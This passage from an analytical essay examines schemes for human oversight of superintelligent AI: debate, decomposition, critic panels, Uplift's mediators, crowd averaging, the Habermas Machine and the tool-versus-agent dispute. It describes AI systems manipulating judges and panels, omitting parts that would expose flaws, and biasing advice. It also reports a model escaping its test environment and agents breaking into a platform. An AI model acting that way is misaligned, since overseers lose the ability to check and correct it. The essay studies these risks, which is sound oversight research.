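Critics can also learn to manipulate the judge. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and held up through much more training. In early trials, though, the critic won almost every time by writing very long arguments, which the judge favoured. The team had to limit the critic to 150 words, which also stopped it from explaining complicated objections properly.

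Some judges may do better if the advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step in front of an AI judge. With the weakest judge, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate. The risk is that if both advisers agree on a wrong answer, neither will argue against it.

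### Splitting a question into parts

The reviewer can also ask for help with smaller questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a method called iterated amplification, which combines answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard question. An official who can't judge whether a vaccine is safe might ask whether it contains a known toxin, whether it resembles any human protein, and whether similar vaccines have caused harm.

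If a reviewer judges advice in parts, the parts have to cover the whole question, and someone has to choose them. If the system chooses, it can leave out the part that would have exposed a flaw in its advice. Small errors in judging the parts also add up. An official who judges each of 20 parts correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 20 right only 67% of the time. Some advice is also hard to judge one part at a time. Each step of a negotiating strategy may look sensible even though the strategy as a whole would provoke a war.

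### Comparing independent systems

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can get trustworthy answers from superintelligent systems without trusting any one of them. Several systems would propose answers and others would look for faults. Drexler expects a conspiracy among them to fail if there are many systems with different training and opposed objectives, they can barely communicate, and a single defector is enough to expose it. He adds that designers have ordinary reasons to want most of these conditions, since varied critics catch more mistakes.

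If five critics each have a 50% chance of exposing a particular lie, all five will miss it about 3% of the time when their failures are independent, but they are no better than one critic when they share the same blind spot. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of correctness. The best panel of three scored just 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes.

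Models may also be biased towards their own work. Elasky and colleagues cite research from 2023 that found this "self-enhancement bias" in AI judges. If a ministry used one model to write its advice and a copy of the same model to review it, the review could be more favourable than the advice deserved.

Even with independent critics, the official has to decide what to do when they disagree. Stopping whenever anyone objects would be safest, but if each of the five critics wrongly objects to 5% of good answers, this rule would block about 23% of good answers. To overrule an objection, the official would have to judge who is right, which they couldn't do in the first place. Drexler argues for a way to set up such a system but reports no experiments with one.

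### Can the less capable govern the more capable?

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed, without saying so, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost tests this on an imagined superintelligence with binding authority over one limited area, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. It genuinely tries to do its job, and people keep the legal right to overrule it. Rost then applies six requirements drawn mostly from political theory:

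| Requirement | What it asks | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow and accept the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it handle only what lower levels of government can't? | Fails, though better design might help |
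| Institutional resilience | Can everything else cope if it breaks down? | Fails, though better design might help |
| Accountability | Can people demand explanations and impose consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools might solve the first problem but not the second. Subsidiarity fails because a system that outperforms every lower institution will keep gaining new responsibilities, each through a legal vote.

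The failures also tend to occur together, because legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people being able to evaluate what the institution does. If people lose that ability, they lose all three protections at once. By contrast, when a central bank explains itself badly, a legislature can still question its governor and appoint a different one.

An obvious objection is that a non-human government is bound to fail standards written for human ones. Rost replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions. This shows that the standards don't fail everything, but not that legitimate government must give comprehensible reasons. Someone who judges governments purely by results could reject that requirement.

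Laypeople already control experts in many fields, which is a good test of the argument. Few legislators could set interest rates well, but they can see whether inflation is on target, hire economists to question the central bank's explanation, and replace its leaders. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a secret commercial formula for predicting reoffending, provided they were warned about its limits and treated it as only one influence on a sentence. Without seeing inside the formula, researchers later compared its predictions with what happened and found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information.

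So people can control an expert without matching the expert's ability. They need results they can observe, rival experts willing to contradict the first, and a realistic way to replace whoever fails. This suggests that Rost's term "comparability" is too strong if it means equal skill, although Rost's account of central banks stresses that legislators can evaluate results independently. In all of these cases, other people supplied the expertise the overseers lacked, but no person could do that for a superintelligence. The rival experts would have to be other AI systems, which again raises the question of whether those systems are independent. Results would also be less reliable evidence, because a superintelligence might influence the measurements people use to judge it.

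The essay *What Success Might Look Like* describes a best case. Alice runs a company whose research she can't follow. Her AI assistant, Bob, explains how the work will affect people and which decisions are hers. She can judge the work from this, much as a shopper can tell whether a product works without knowing how to make it. AI systems from another company and a human employee, Charlie, question Bob about his plans. The essay concedes that Charlie would never catch Bob in a deliberate deception. It relies on another AI to catch him, and it assumes that the technical problem of making these systems follow human instructions has been solved.

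## Groups of people as intermediaries

A ministry whose official can't judge a vaccine design could replace the official with a group. One member may know something the official doesn't, and if the members make different mistakes, those mistakes may partly cancel out. A group is also harder to bribe than one person. The group could vote on each finished answer, but in a mediated design it takes part earlier, while the system is still producing the answer.

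### Mediated artificial superintelligence

David Kelley of the AGI Laboratory, a small private research group, proposed "mediated artificial superintelligence", or mASI, in 2018. People and software would form one system that thinks better than either could alone. The laboratory's working version was called Uplift. (What Rivelli calls "mediated control" is a different arrangement, in which people adopt fixed programs that an AI has written.)

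Uplift stored its ideas as points in a large network and attached emotional values to each one. Atreides (2023), in *The Complex Chaos of Cognitive Biases and Emotional Observers*, describes these ideas as competing for a limited working memory, with the emotional values helping determine which ones the system pursued. Before that selection, people called mediators looked at an idea, added context and rated it emotionally.

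Suppose a health ministry's system is evaluating the idea of closing schools for six weeks. A mediator who is a nurse might add that hospitals would lose staff who had to stay home with their children, and rate the idea as frightening. A teacher might rate it as sad but bearable. The idea then goes into the selection with their context and ratings attached, and may lose to one that would otherwise have ranked lower.

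The design also filters out poor mediators, and the effect depends on how it identifies them. Dropping someone who types nonsense is harmless, but a filter that drops whoever disagrees with the others would remove the nurse if she were the only one who had thought about hospital staffing.

Kelley's project claimed that many mediators cancel out each other's biases, and that the system depends on people so completely that it stops thinking "when the humans walk away". If the second claim were true, this dependence would be a stronger protection than a veto, because nobody would have to spot a bad answer to stop the system.

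The mediators' main job, however, was to improve the system's thinking, and a group recruited for its perspectives doesn't necessarily have the authority to refuse. Atreides (2023) argues in *The Human Governance Problem* that groups become superintelligent when they work together in ways that reduce bias, and that even the most intelligent AI would benefit from human perspectives. Atreides also opposes giving people much more power, and warns against AI that serves popular opinion, because social media algorithms do so much to shape that opinion.

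### The reasoning test

To test the idea, Kelley's group gave a reasoning test to more than 30 individuals, one team working without the system, and the mASI, which scored the maximum 23 points. According to promotional material reproduced in Mind Matters' *Can Uplift, a “Hive Mind” Chatbot, Solve Your Business Problems?*, the laboratory's preliminary studies showed that average people using such a system outpaced a trained team of highly intelligent people.

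One team and one mASI are too few to separate the effect of the system from the abilities of the people in each group. A maximum score also can't show how much better the mASI was, because a stronger system would have got the same score.

A more basic problem is that the mediators could have supplied the answers themselves. When Mind Matters asked the computer scientist Eric Holloway about Uplift, he called it "Soylent AI", after a film in which a food turns out to be made of people. He pointed out that a person reviewing the prompts could guide the software to a sensible response or adjust the response directly.

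Pooling answers can be very effective without any machine. If ten people each solved half of the puzzles independently, and all recognised a correct solution when someone proposed it, the whole group would miss a given puzzle only about once in 1,000 attempts. They would have a 98% chance of solving all 23 puzzles. This estimate is too optimistic, because real people tend to get stuck on the same hard puzzles, but it shows that the software might have needed to contribute very little. A better experiment would have compared the same mediators with and without the software, giving them the same screens and a simple way to combine their answers in both cases.

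The test doesn't support the claim about bias either. The project's posted results include no measure of bias, and a puzzle with one correct answer is an odd choice for measuring it. To test for bias, researchers could give mediators and individuals questions known to trigger particular errors, then count the errors in each group's decisions.

The later papers don't fill the gap. *Philosophy 2.0* (2022) proposes applying the "debiasing" of mASI systems to philosophy, and *The Human Governance Problem* says that AI could reduce bias in policy advice more than the most disciplined people can. *E-governance Experimental Framework Using a Mediated Artificial Superintelligence (mASI) System Research Study* (2021) comes closer to a useful test, but it only proposes giving a fixed set of questions to different groups using different methods and comparing the quality of the results.

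In 2023 Atreides and Kelley reported software that detects cognitive biases in text. According to Atreides, it outperformed the average person. Such a detector could help a group by flagging biased arguments before a vote, but its ability to find bias in a document doesn't show that a group using it would make less biased decisions.

### Thinking without the mediators

Atreides's own account of Uplift undermines the claim that the system stopped thinking when people left. The developers built a "Bypass" function that let researchers question the system without involving the mediators. On 12 February 2021, Atreides used it to ask whether Uplift would choose human extinction or the killing of millions to prevent it. Uplift replied with two labels from its network, "[no Kobayashi maru] [save the millions]".

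The first label refers to an unwinnable test in *Star Trek*, and Atreides reads the reply as a refusal to accept that there were only two options. Without that interpretation, the six words are hardly an answer. Atreides says they were so brief because the bypass also skipped the usual step in which a language model turned the system's ideas into sentences. That may be right, or mediators may normally have supplied much of the meaning. One exchange isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

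Either way, the system produced something without mediators. Atreides also writes that such systems grow, learn and "think" independently of human interaction. For the project's final exercise, in January 2022, Uplift was to advise a small country. It researched the country without the team's intervention, then produced a 13-page report. Atreides calls this the project's final milestone and, in November 2023, still considered Uplift the most advanced AI system by a wide margin because of it.

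As defenders could point out, mediators did influence these answers, because they had already shaped the network the answers drew on, but that influence was in the past. If a ministry expected the system to stop whenever its panel was absent, it would need software that could not run without the panel. Uplift's developers, however, could route a question around the mediators whenever they liked.

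### What averaging can cancel

The claim that groups cancel out biases has a respected precedent in a 1907 study by the statistician Francis Galton, which Atreides cites. Galton examined 787 guesses of the weight of an ox at a livestock fair. Many were far off, some too high and others too low, but the middle guess was within 1% of the true weight.

Whether this happens depends on how closely people's errors are related. Suppose n people each make an estimate, and the variance of each person's error is σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

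σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If n people's errors each have variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. With uncorrelated errors, this is σ²/n, so the average of 100 people has a hundredth of one person's variance. If ρ is 0.3, the variance is 0.307σ², and the 100 people count as only about three independent ones (1/0.307 ≈ 3.3). Recruiting another 9,900 people barely helps, because the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays at 0.3σ². Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would make the original 100 count as about nine.

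A bias that everyone shares does not shrink at all. If each person's estimate is off by b on average, the expected squared error of the group's average is

b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose a city will need 1,000 hospital beds, and the ministry asks 100 people to predict the number. Each person's random error has a standard deviation of 200 beds. If the errors are unrelated and nobody has a systematic bias, the average prediction will typically be within about 20 beds of the truth. But if everyone learned from textbooks about a milder virus and therefore guesses 150 too low on average, the average prediction will be close to 850. A second panel with the same education would also predict about 850, which might persuade the ministry that the figure is reliable.

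Majority voting in a large group magnifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

*Collective Cognition*, a set of notes on how groups think, makes a related criticism of popular writing about the wisdom of crowds. Averaging works when guesses are scattered independently around the right answer, but science and democracy depend heavily on people influencing each other. Averaging has a further problem in mASI because emotional ratings have no correct value to scatter around, so if a thousand mediators all find vaccination frightening, averaging their ratings does not remove the fear.

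The project was right to want varied mediators but wrong to stress having many of them. Twenty people with different jobs, politics and sources of information could be more useful than 1,000 followers of the same blog.

### A panel that listens to one AI

People with different backgrounds can still make the same mistake if they all take advice from the same system. The earlier experiments on automation bias studied individual reviewers, but in a group the bias also makes people's errors more alike.

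Suppose each of the 100 people first forms an independent estimate of the beds needed, then moves 40% of the way towards the AI's figure. If the AI's errors are as large as one person's, the correlation between the final estimates is

ρ = 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.31

The group has fallen from 100 independent judges to about three. How much this hurts its accuracy depends on the adviser:

| What the 100 people hear | Typical error of their average |
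|---|---|
| No advice | 20 beds |
| One AI as error-prone as a single person | 81 beds |
| Five such AIs with independent errors, each advising 20 people | 38 beds |
| One AI ten times as accurate as a single person | 14 beds |

As the last row shows, an honest superintelligence would improve the panel's average, so a ministry would have reason to let members use its advice. But suppose the same AI inflates its figure by 500 to get the city to build too many beds. The average rises by 200 beds, whether the panel has ten members or 10,000. Adding people protects against their unrelated errors but not against a bias they all absorbed from one source.

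Experiments show that social influence can make a group's judgments more or less accurate. Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, had 144 students answer factual questions several times. When the students could see one another's estimates, they gave more similar answers and grew more confident, but the group became no more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that exchanging estimates improved a group's average when no member had much more influence than the rest. When one person was at the centre of the network, the result depended on whether that person was accurate. An AI that every member consults is in the same central position.

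AI can also narrow the range of ideas that people start from. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), writers who received story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but those stories were more similar to each other than stories by writers working alone.

Adding more AI models to the group isn't a simple solution. *Wisdom from Diversity* tested how language models respond to headlines that tend to provoke bias. Averaging several models' responses could make bias worse because the models were too similar. Methods that weighted the models differently from case to case did better, and mixed groups of people and models did better still, with the models contributing accuracy and the people contributing diversity. This result is encouraging for the basic idea behind mASI, but the people help only as long as they haven't already adopted the models' views.

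The ministry could record each member's estimate before and after showing them the AI's. If the panel's average moves from 1,020 beds to 1,220, officials at least know how far the AI moved it and can ask why. This works for a number of beds, but if the panel were assessing a vaccine that no member understands, the first estimates would be guesses, so it would help little that they were made independently.

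### Swarm systems

Louis Rosenberg's company, Unanimous AI, tries to get more from a group than an average of its members' answers. In its earlier system, members saw the possible answers arranged around a screen and pulled a shared marker towards the ones they preferred, changing direction as it moved if they wished. The software could therefore use how strongly members held their views and how readily they gave way, as well as the answers they would have given in a survey.

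In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Patel et al., 2019), small groups of radiologists used this system to diagnose pneumonia. The groups were more accurate than the radiologists working alone, and combining the groups' diagnoses with an AI's was more accurate than using either alone. This is relevant to oversight because the people and the AI made different enough errors that combining their diagnoses helped. But the radiologists were experts judging images of a familiar disease, which is very different from judging a superintelligence's work in biology.

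Rosenberg (2025), in *Collective Superintelligence*, argues that statistical methods of combining opinions suit narrow tasks such as forecasting but work poorly on complex, open-ended problems. His newer method, conversational swarm intelligence, is meant to let groups of any size hold a discussion. The software divides people into small chat groups and places an AI agent in each. The agent picks out points from its group's conversation and passes them to agents in other groups, which raise them there. A good argument can then spread through thousands of people, although nobody could follow a single conversation of that size.

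In one of the company's studies, people who took a standard test of abstract reasoning alone got 45.6% of the questions right, while groups of about 35 using the chat system got 80.5%. Most of this gap may come from having a group at all. A plain vote will often pick the right answer even if fewer than half the members choose it, as long as the wrong votes are spread over several options. The company sells the system it tested, so an independent comparison with a plain vote would be useful.

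Rosenberg's agents would have a lot of power if someone used the method to oversee AI. A nurse in one group learns what a virologist in another group thinks only through an agent's version of it. If one model wrote all those versions, it could tone down an objection in every group at once. The ministry could keep the superintelligence out of this role, use simpler software to carry messages, and let members read the original conversations, though few members would have time to read many of them.

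### The Habermas Machine

Averaging people's answers can cancel out errors, but some disagreements are not errors. If half a panel would accept two weeks of lost schooling to prevent a death and the other half would accept ten, the average of six weeks is no closer to a true value, and perhaps nobody wants it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for such questions, built by a team mostly from Google DeepMind. The team named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how citizens can reach agreement through reasoned discussion.

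Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view. A second model, trained to predict people's preferences, estimates how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The members then criticise the winning statement, the system writes new versions in response, and the members choose between the results.

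More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The revised statements gave weight to dissenting members' criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. The team also ran the process with a virtual citizens' assembly chosen to resemble the British population.

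This is better evidence than anything available for mASI, but a 56% preference is a modest lead, and the human mediators were paid participants, not professionals. The machine also doesn't check facts. If every member of the ministry's panel believes that the vaccine causes infertility, they would rate a well-drafted statement of that belief very highly.

The method also searches for wording that people will endorse. That is harmless when the aim is to express what they already think, and the second model's predictions make it much quicker than asking everyone about every draft. A superintelligence could use the same search to find wording that gets a panel to accept outcomes that serve the system's goals. The panel might not be able to tell a fair compromise from a successful manipulation, since both might look like a statement that nearly everyone likes. It would be safer to have a weaker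 system draft the statements and to let members write their first opinions before they see any of the superintelligence's output.

### Buterin's steering wheel

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published the proposal *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* in 2025. He starts from two familiar complaints about democratic systems: each voter has so little influence that few think hard about their choice, and low turnout makes a vote easier to capture. He proposes asking people for much less, perhaps a few hundred bits of information in all, but making each bit a carefully considered judgement. AI systems would then make the huge number of everyday decisions in line with those judgements.

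Buterin prefers the engine to be an open market rather than a single AI. Anyone could enter a model, a hand-written answer or a mixture of the two. With a single AI, people can't tell whether it treats them fairly if its workings are secret, and if they are public, an attacker can run a copy at home and try inputs until one produces the decision they want.

In one version, which Buterin calls distilled human judgement, entrants answer every question in a large set, and a human jury answers a small sample of the same questions. The entrants whose answers best match the jury's earn the most and have the most influence on the final result. Buterin's example is dividing money among open-source software projects. Jurors compare pairs of projects and say how much more one contributed than the other, and the market extends their judgements to a network of projects far too big for any jury to examine.

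Another version is the economist Robin Hanson's futarchy, in which people vote on a measure of success and markets predict which policy would raise it most. It has the same problem as the hospital's predictor in the earlier example, because the outcome can test only the forecasts for the policy the government adopts.

Distilled judgement would save the ministry a lot of work. A jury could spend a day on each of a few dozen answers instead of skimming 100,000. Its members would be less tired, and entrants couldn't tell in advance which answers the jury would examine.

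But a small sample can easily miss rare harms. If one answer in 1,000 would do harm and a jury examines 500 chosen at random, it has only a 39% chance of seeing a harmful one. The jury would almost certainly see a fault that affects one answer in 100. The ministry could send its riskiest answers to the jury more often, if it could identify them.

The market also pays entrants for agreeing with the jury, so it has the same weakness as training an AI on human approval. When the jurors can't evaluate a vaccine, an entrant earns most by predicting what they will wrongly believe about it. The market seems much better suited to questions that the jury should decide, such as how to divide a budget, than to whether a molecule is safe.

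### Who chooses the group, and who can capture it

All these designs leave important choices to someone outside the group. In Uplift's case, the founders made many of them before any mediator arrived. *Biasing in an Independent Core Observer Model Artificial General Intelligence Cognitive Architecture* (2020) uses "biasing" to mean deliberately giving the system its starting values. These included a Western model of emotions, a hierarchy of needs and a moral theory called SSIVA, which Atreides describes as Kelley's personal philosophy. Mediators could adjust the system's view of a particular idea, but the system already had its founder's ethics.

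The same applies to systems that Atreides planned for governments. Atreides chose four writers, four comedians, four poets and four philosophers for a demonstration system to favour, and suggests giving a national adviser a fondness for the country's culture. This would help it explain policies in terms that people understand and, according to Atreides, put an existing human bias to good use by making the public accept it as one of their own. That acceptance is a reason for caution with an intermediary, because people tend to check members of their own group less carefully, and a system that shares their tastes may not share their interests.

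A ministry could avoid favouritism by drawing its panel at random from the population, as many citizens' assemblies do. A larger panel is then more likely to include members of small minorities, a separate benefit from the one in the averaging formula. If 5% of people belong to the minority whose district the system proposes to seal off, a random panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of them. With 100 members, the chance is below 1%. Random selection doesn't determine who writes the question or briefs the panel, and people who refuse to serve may differ from those who agree.

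Putting members of the minority on the panel doesn't guarantee the minority's protection. Atreides proposes weighting influence by numbers, so that groups making up 50%, 40% and 10% of the population would have the same shares of influence, instead of the largest group taking everything. That could work for dividing a budget, but sealing a district is a yes-or-no decision, and a group with 10% of the influence won't stop it. Protecting the minority would require a rule that the panel can't vote away, such as a right to appeal to a court.

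The way a group combines its answers also determines how many members an attacker needs. Suppose ten of the 100 people estimating hospital beds take bribes from a building company and each adds 2,000 to their figure. The average rises by 200 beds. The median, the middle estimate when all are sorted, rises by only about 30, and the company would need to bribe around half the panel to raise the median as high as it liked. Secret ballots make bribery harder still, because the company can't check whether the people it bribed did as they agreed. Online panels must also confirm that each member is a real person, or one attacker with enough AI-run accounts could control the majority.

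These precautions don't stop someone who can bypass the panel, as anyone on the AGI Laboratory's research team with access to the bypass could. A ministry could require several officials from different institutions to approve each use of such a function, and publish a record each time, so that nobody could pass off an unreviewed answer as one a panel had approved.

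## Advisory and autonomous systems compared

A research team with a bypass can leave the panel out of one answer, but an organisation can leave people out altogether by building an autonomous system. If that system works faster and better, competitors may feel pressure to copy it. A safe advisory design does little good if everyone has stopped using it, so a fair comparison has to cover usefulness as well as danger.

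### Karnofsky's case for tools

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, the research group where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked, for assuming that advanced AI would have to be an agent rather than a tool. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* is a post that reproduces this part of the critique, in which he argued that tools should be "our default picture" of advanced AI because practically all existing software could run as a tool.

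Holden Karnofsky thought programmers could make a tool instead of an agent by leaving out the instruction to execute the best-scoring action. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it comes up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out the killing plan if it scored higher, but a person reading a tool's list would presumably choose the cures.

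Karnofsky had already heard several objections. Some people expected AI to become powerful by rewriting its own code and thought this would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool. Others pointed out that a tool needs data and that collecting data is a kind of action. He answered that a tool could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more. People could then stop reviewing particular kinds of request once those requests clearly worked as intended.

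Karnofsky was also told that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He thought that anyone this reckless would ignore research on safe agents too, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

Yudkowsky's main reply, as *Superintelligence 16* summarises it, was that a tool that avoids catastrophe is hard to specify formally. Engineers have to turn "show the user the plan" into something a program can score. If they score how closely the user's beliefs match the plan's real consequences, the program can do well by picking a plan that is easy to explain, even if it isn't a good one. Most software also acts without waiting for the user's approval, as when a car's computer adjusts the fuel mixture many times a second.

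*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend being made an agent. Suppose a health ministry asks an advisory AI how it could best fight an epidemic with the resources it has. The AI is the ministry's most capable resource, so the best plan may well be to let the AI run the response. The official could approve that plan for good reasons, without being deceived by the AI.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about much of this. *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) and a longer companion document explain that in 2012 he had suspected experts were unworried about AI because they had the tool argument in mind, but he then found no AI researchers making it. The companion, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool,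 and that modern neural networks were much harder to inspect than he had hoped. He still thought tools might work, but he saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

### Gwern's case that agents will win

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the fullest argument against relying on tools. It argues that agents will be more useful than tools and better at learning.

The usefulness argument for autonomous systems is that people want results more than advice. A traveller, for example, wants directions only as a means of arriving. An autonomous system can also replace the person who would have followed the advice, and the case for replacing them gets stronger as the system improves.

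Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the computer suggested, and their choices still helped them win. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

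Chess is a favourable case for this argument because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A ministry also needs people to decide what it should try to achieve, however fast the machine is.

The argument about learning is that an agent can choose what to look at next, while a tool learns from whatever data people give it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it explored positions that never appear in human games. Gwern adds that programs trained only on human games can respond badly to terrible strategies, because good players never use them and so the records contain no examples.

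Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, in which case it performs exactly as a tool would, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also covers only performance, and an agent that can take helpful actions can take harmful ones too.

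Some of these advantages don't require much power over the world. AlphaGo explored a simulated board, where its mistakes hurt nobody. Bengio and colleagues would likewise let the code around Scientist AI run searches and simulations, as long as each one reduces error on the current question. But nobody has a simulator that shows how a frightened city will react to a quarantine, so a system that could try quarantines on real cities would learn things a tool could not.

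Gwern also doubts that Google Maps, Karnofsky's main example, is purely a tool. Many drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and the app then collects data on the result. Google presumably also runs constant experiments to increase use. YouTube went further when it switched from recommending videos based on predictions of what people would watch next to recommending them for their later effects on viewers. The lead researcher said "We can really lead the users toward a different state" and called the change YouTube's largest launch improvement in two years. Viewers still decided what to watch, so the system was advisory in form, but its designers had rewarded it for changing what people did.

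### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes that people could get everything they want from a superintelligence without building one unified mind. AI would instead provide a growing range of services, each doing a limited task, including some that develop new services. In the ministry, one service might design vaccines, another predict side effects and another plan deliveries. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress would not depend on them.

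In a passage Gwern quotes, Bostrom argued that writing special-purpose software for every job in a modern economy was infeasible, because the jobs would change before the programmers finished. Drexler's answer is to automate the programming too.

Drexler is also more optimistic than Gwern about competition. He distinguishes taking part in research from guiding and monitoring it, which he thinks people can do from outside the main loop without slowing it down. He sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI, since a leader can get excellent plans from a service and still choose among them. This argument seems more plausible for setting a yearly budget than for responding to a missile attack, where the time spent choosing may decide the outcome.

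Drexler agrees that an adviser can search for good plans without searching for persuasive words. He concedes that competition may still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages", and that preventing a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent needs further study.

### Bostrom's verdict on the four types

In Bostrom's comparison, an oracle's clearest advantage is that designers can use every available method of control, though he does not conclude that it is simply the safest choice. *From Superinelligence*, a reader's notes on the comparison, records that physical confinement and limited goals apply fully to oracles, only partly to genies, and not at all to sovereigns, which designers must get right the first time. An oracle also needs less understanding of what people intend than a genie does. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom adds that anyone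 planning to confine a genie tightly might do better to ask it for blueprints.

An oracle's disadvantage is that it gives great power to whoever controls it, with little protection against foolish use. Genies have the same problem. Once a sovereign is running, nobody can hijack it, and its designers might have built in safeguards against foolish instructions. These protections help only if the designers also gave it good goals, because they may never get a chance to correct it.

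Bostrom is more critical of tools, writing that their apparent safety "may be illusory" because a tool able to replace a superintelligent agent would need an extremely powerful internal search. Such a search might plan how to carry out its own work, and that plan could begin with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt. Although Karnofsky's tool never executes the plans it finds for the user, it has to execute its plan for searching. If agent-like behaviour is likely to appear anyway, Bostrom would rather build an agent deliberately, so that programmers can see more easily what it is trying to do.

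*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also plays down the difference between advisory and autonomous systems. It classes an oracle that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text, with less control and a narrower channel for acting than other agents. On this view, placing a human between the system and the world limits how much the system can do but doesn't change what kind of system it is.

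### The dispute since 2025

The best-known current advocate of tools is Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AI in terms of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre would forbid systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people. With suitable safeguards, he would still allow a very capable system that is narrow, or a general one that only answers questions.

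He would enforce this with legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and with strict liability for harm caused by systems that come close to combining all three properties. Developers could escape the strictest rules by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive. Any autonomy it had would need a guarantee that included the probability of the system exceeding its limits and a good reason to believe that figure.

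Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive, but argues that people can wait for a safe superintelligence and might not recover from a dangerous one. Much of the harm from waiting would fall on people who die of those diseases in the meantime. He also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. His proposal relies on law to keep an oracle from becoming an agent, because the technology alone may not.

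He still held this position in a May 2026 podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*. LawZero, in its work on Scientist AI, also aims for useful systems without goals of their own.

Commercial AI has mostly developed as Gwern argued it would. For a few years after 2022, the best-known AI products mainly answered questions, as Karnofsky had expected. Companies have since built agents that write software, use computers and work in large teams. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two reasons: customers want agents, and AI tends to behave more like an agent as developers train it to be more effective. It mentions an OpenAI model, o1, that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

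The history of language models provides evidence for both sides. These models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on anything, which suggests that a tool can learn a great deal. However, Gwern had considered the danger of agent-like behaviour inside a tool mostly theoretical, and he took it more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, which had also learned only to predict text, could imitate agents.

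The move to agents counts against Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would work as a tool by default, but not against his separate claim that a tool would be far safer than an agent. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The cost of the human step

Gwern explains the cost of keeping people involved with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If review takes a share h of the original time, and everything else becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

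1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose a ministry takes 100 days to produce a plan, of which officials spend 5 on review. AI then does the other 95 days' work 100 times faster, in 0.95 days. The plan now takes 5.95 days, which makes the process about 17 times faster. Even if the AI's work took no time, the 5 days of review would remain, so the process could be at most 20 times faster.

In the same example, the pressure to cut the review grows. Halving it would originally have saved 2.5 days out of 100, but now saves 2.5 days out of 5.95, or 42%. A rival that drops review finishes in less than a day, compared with nearly six days for the ministry that keeps it.

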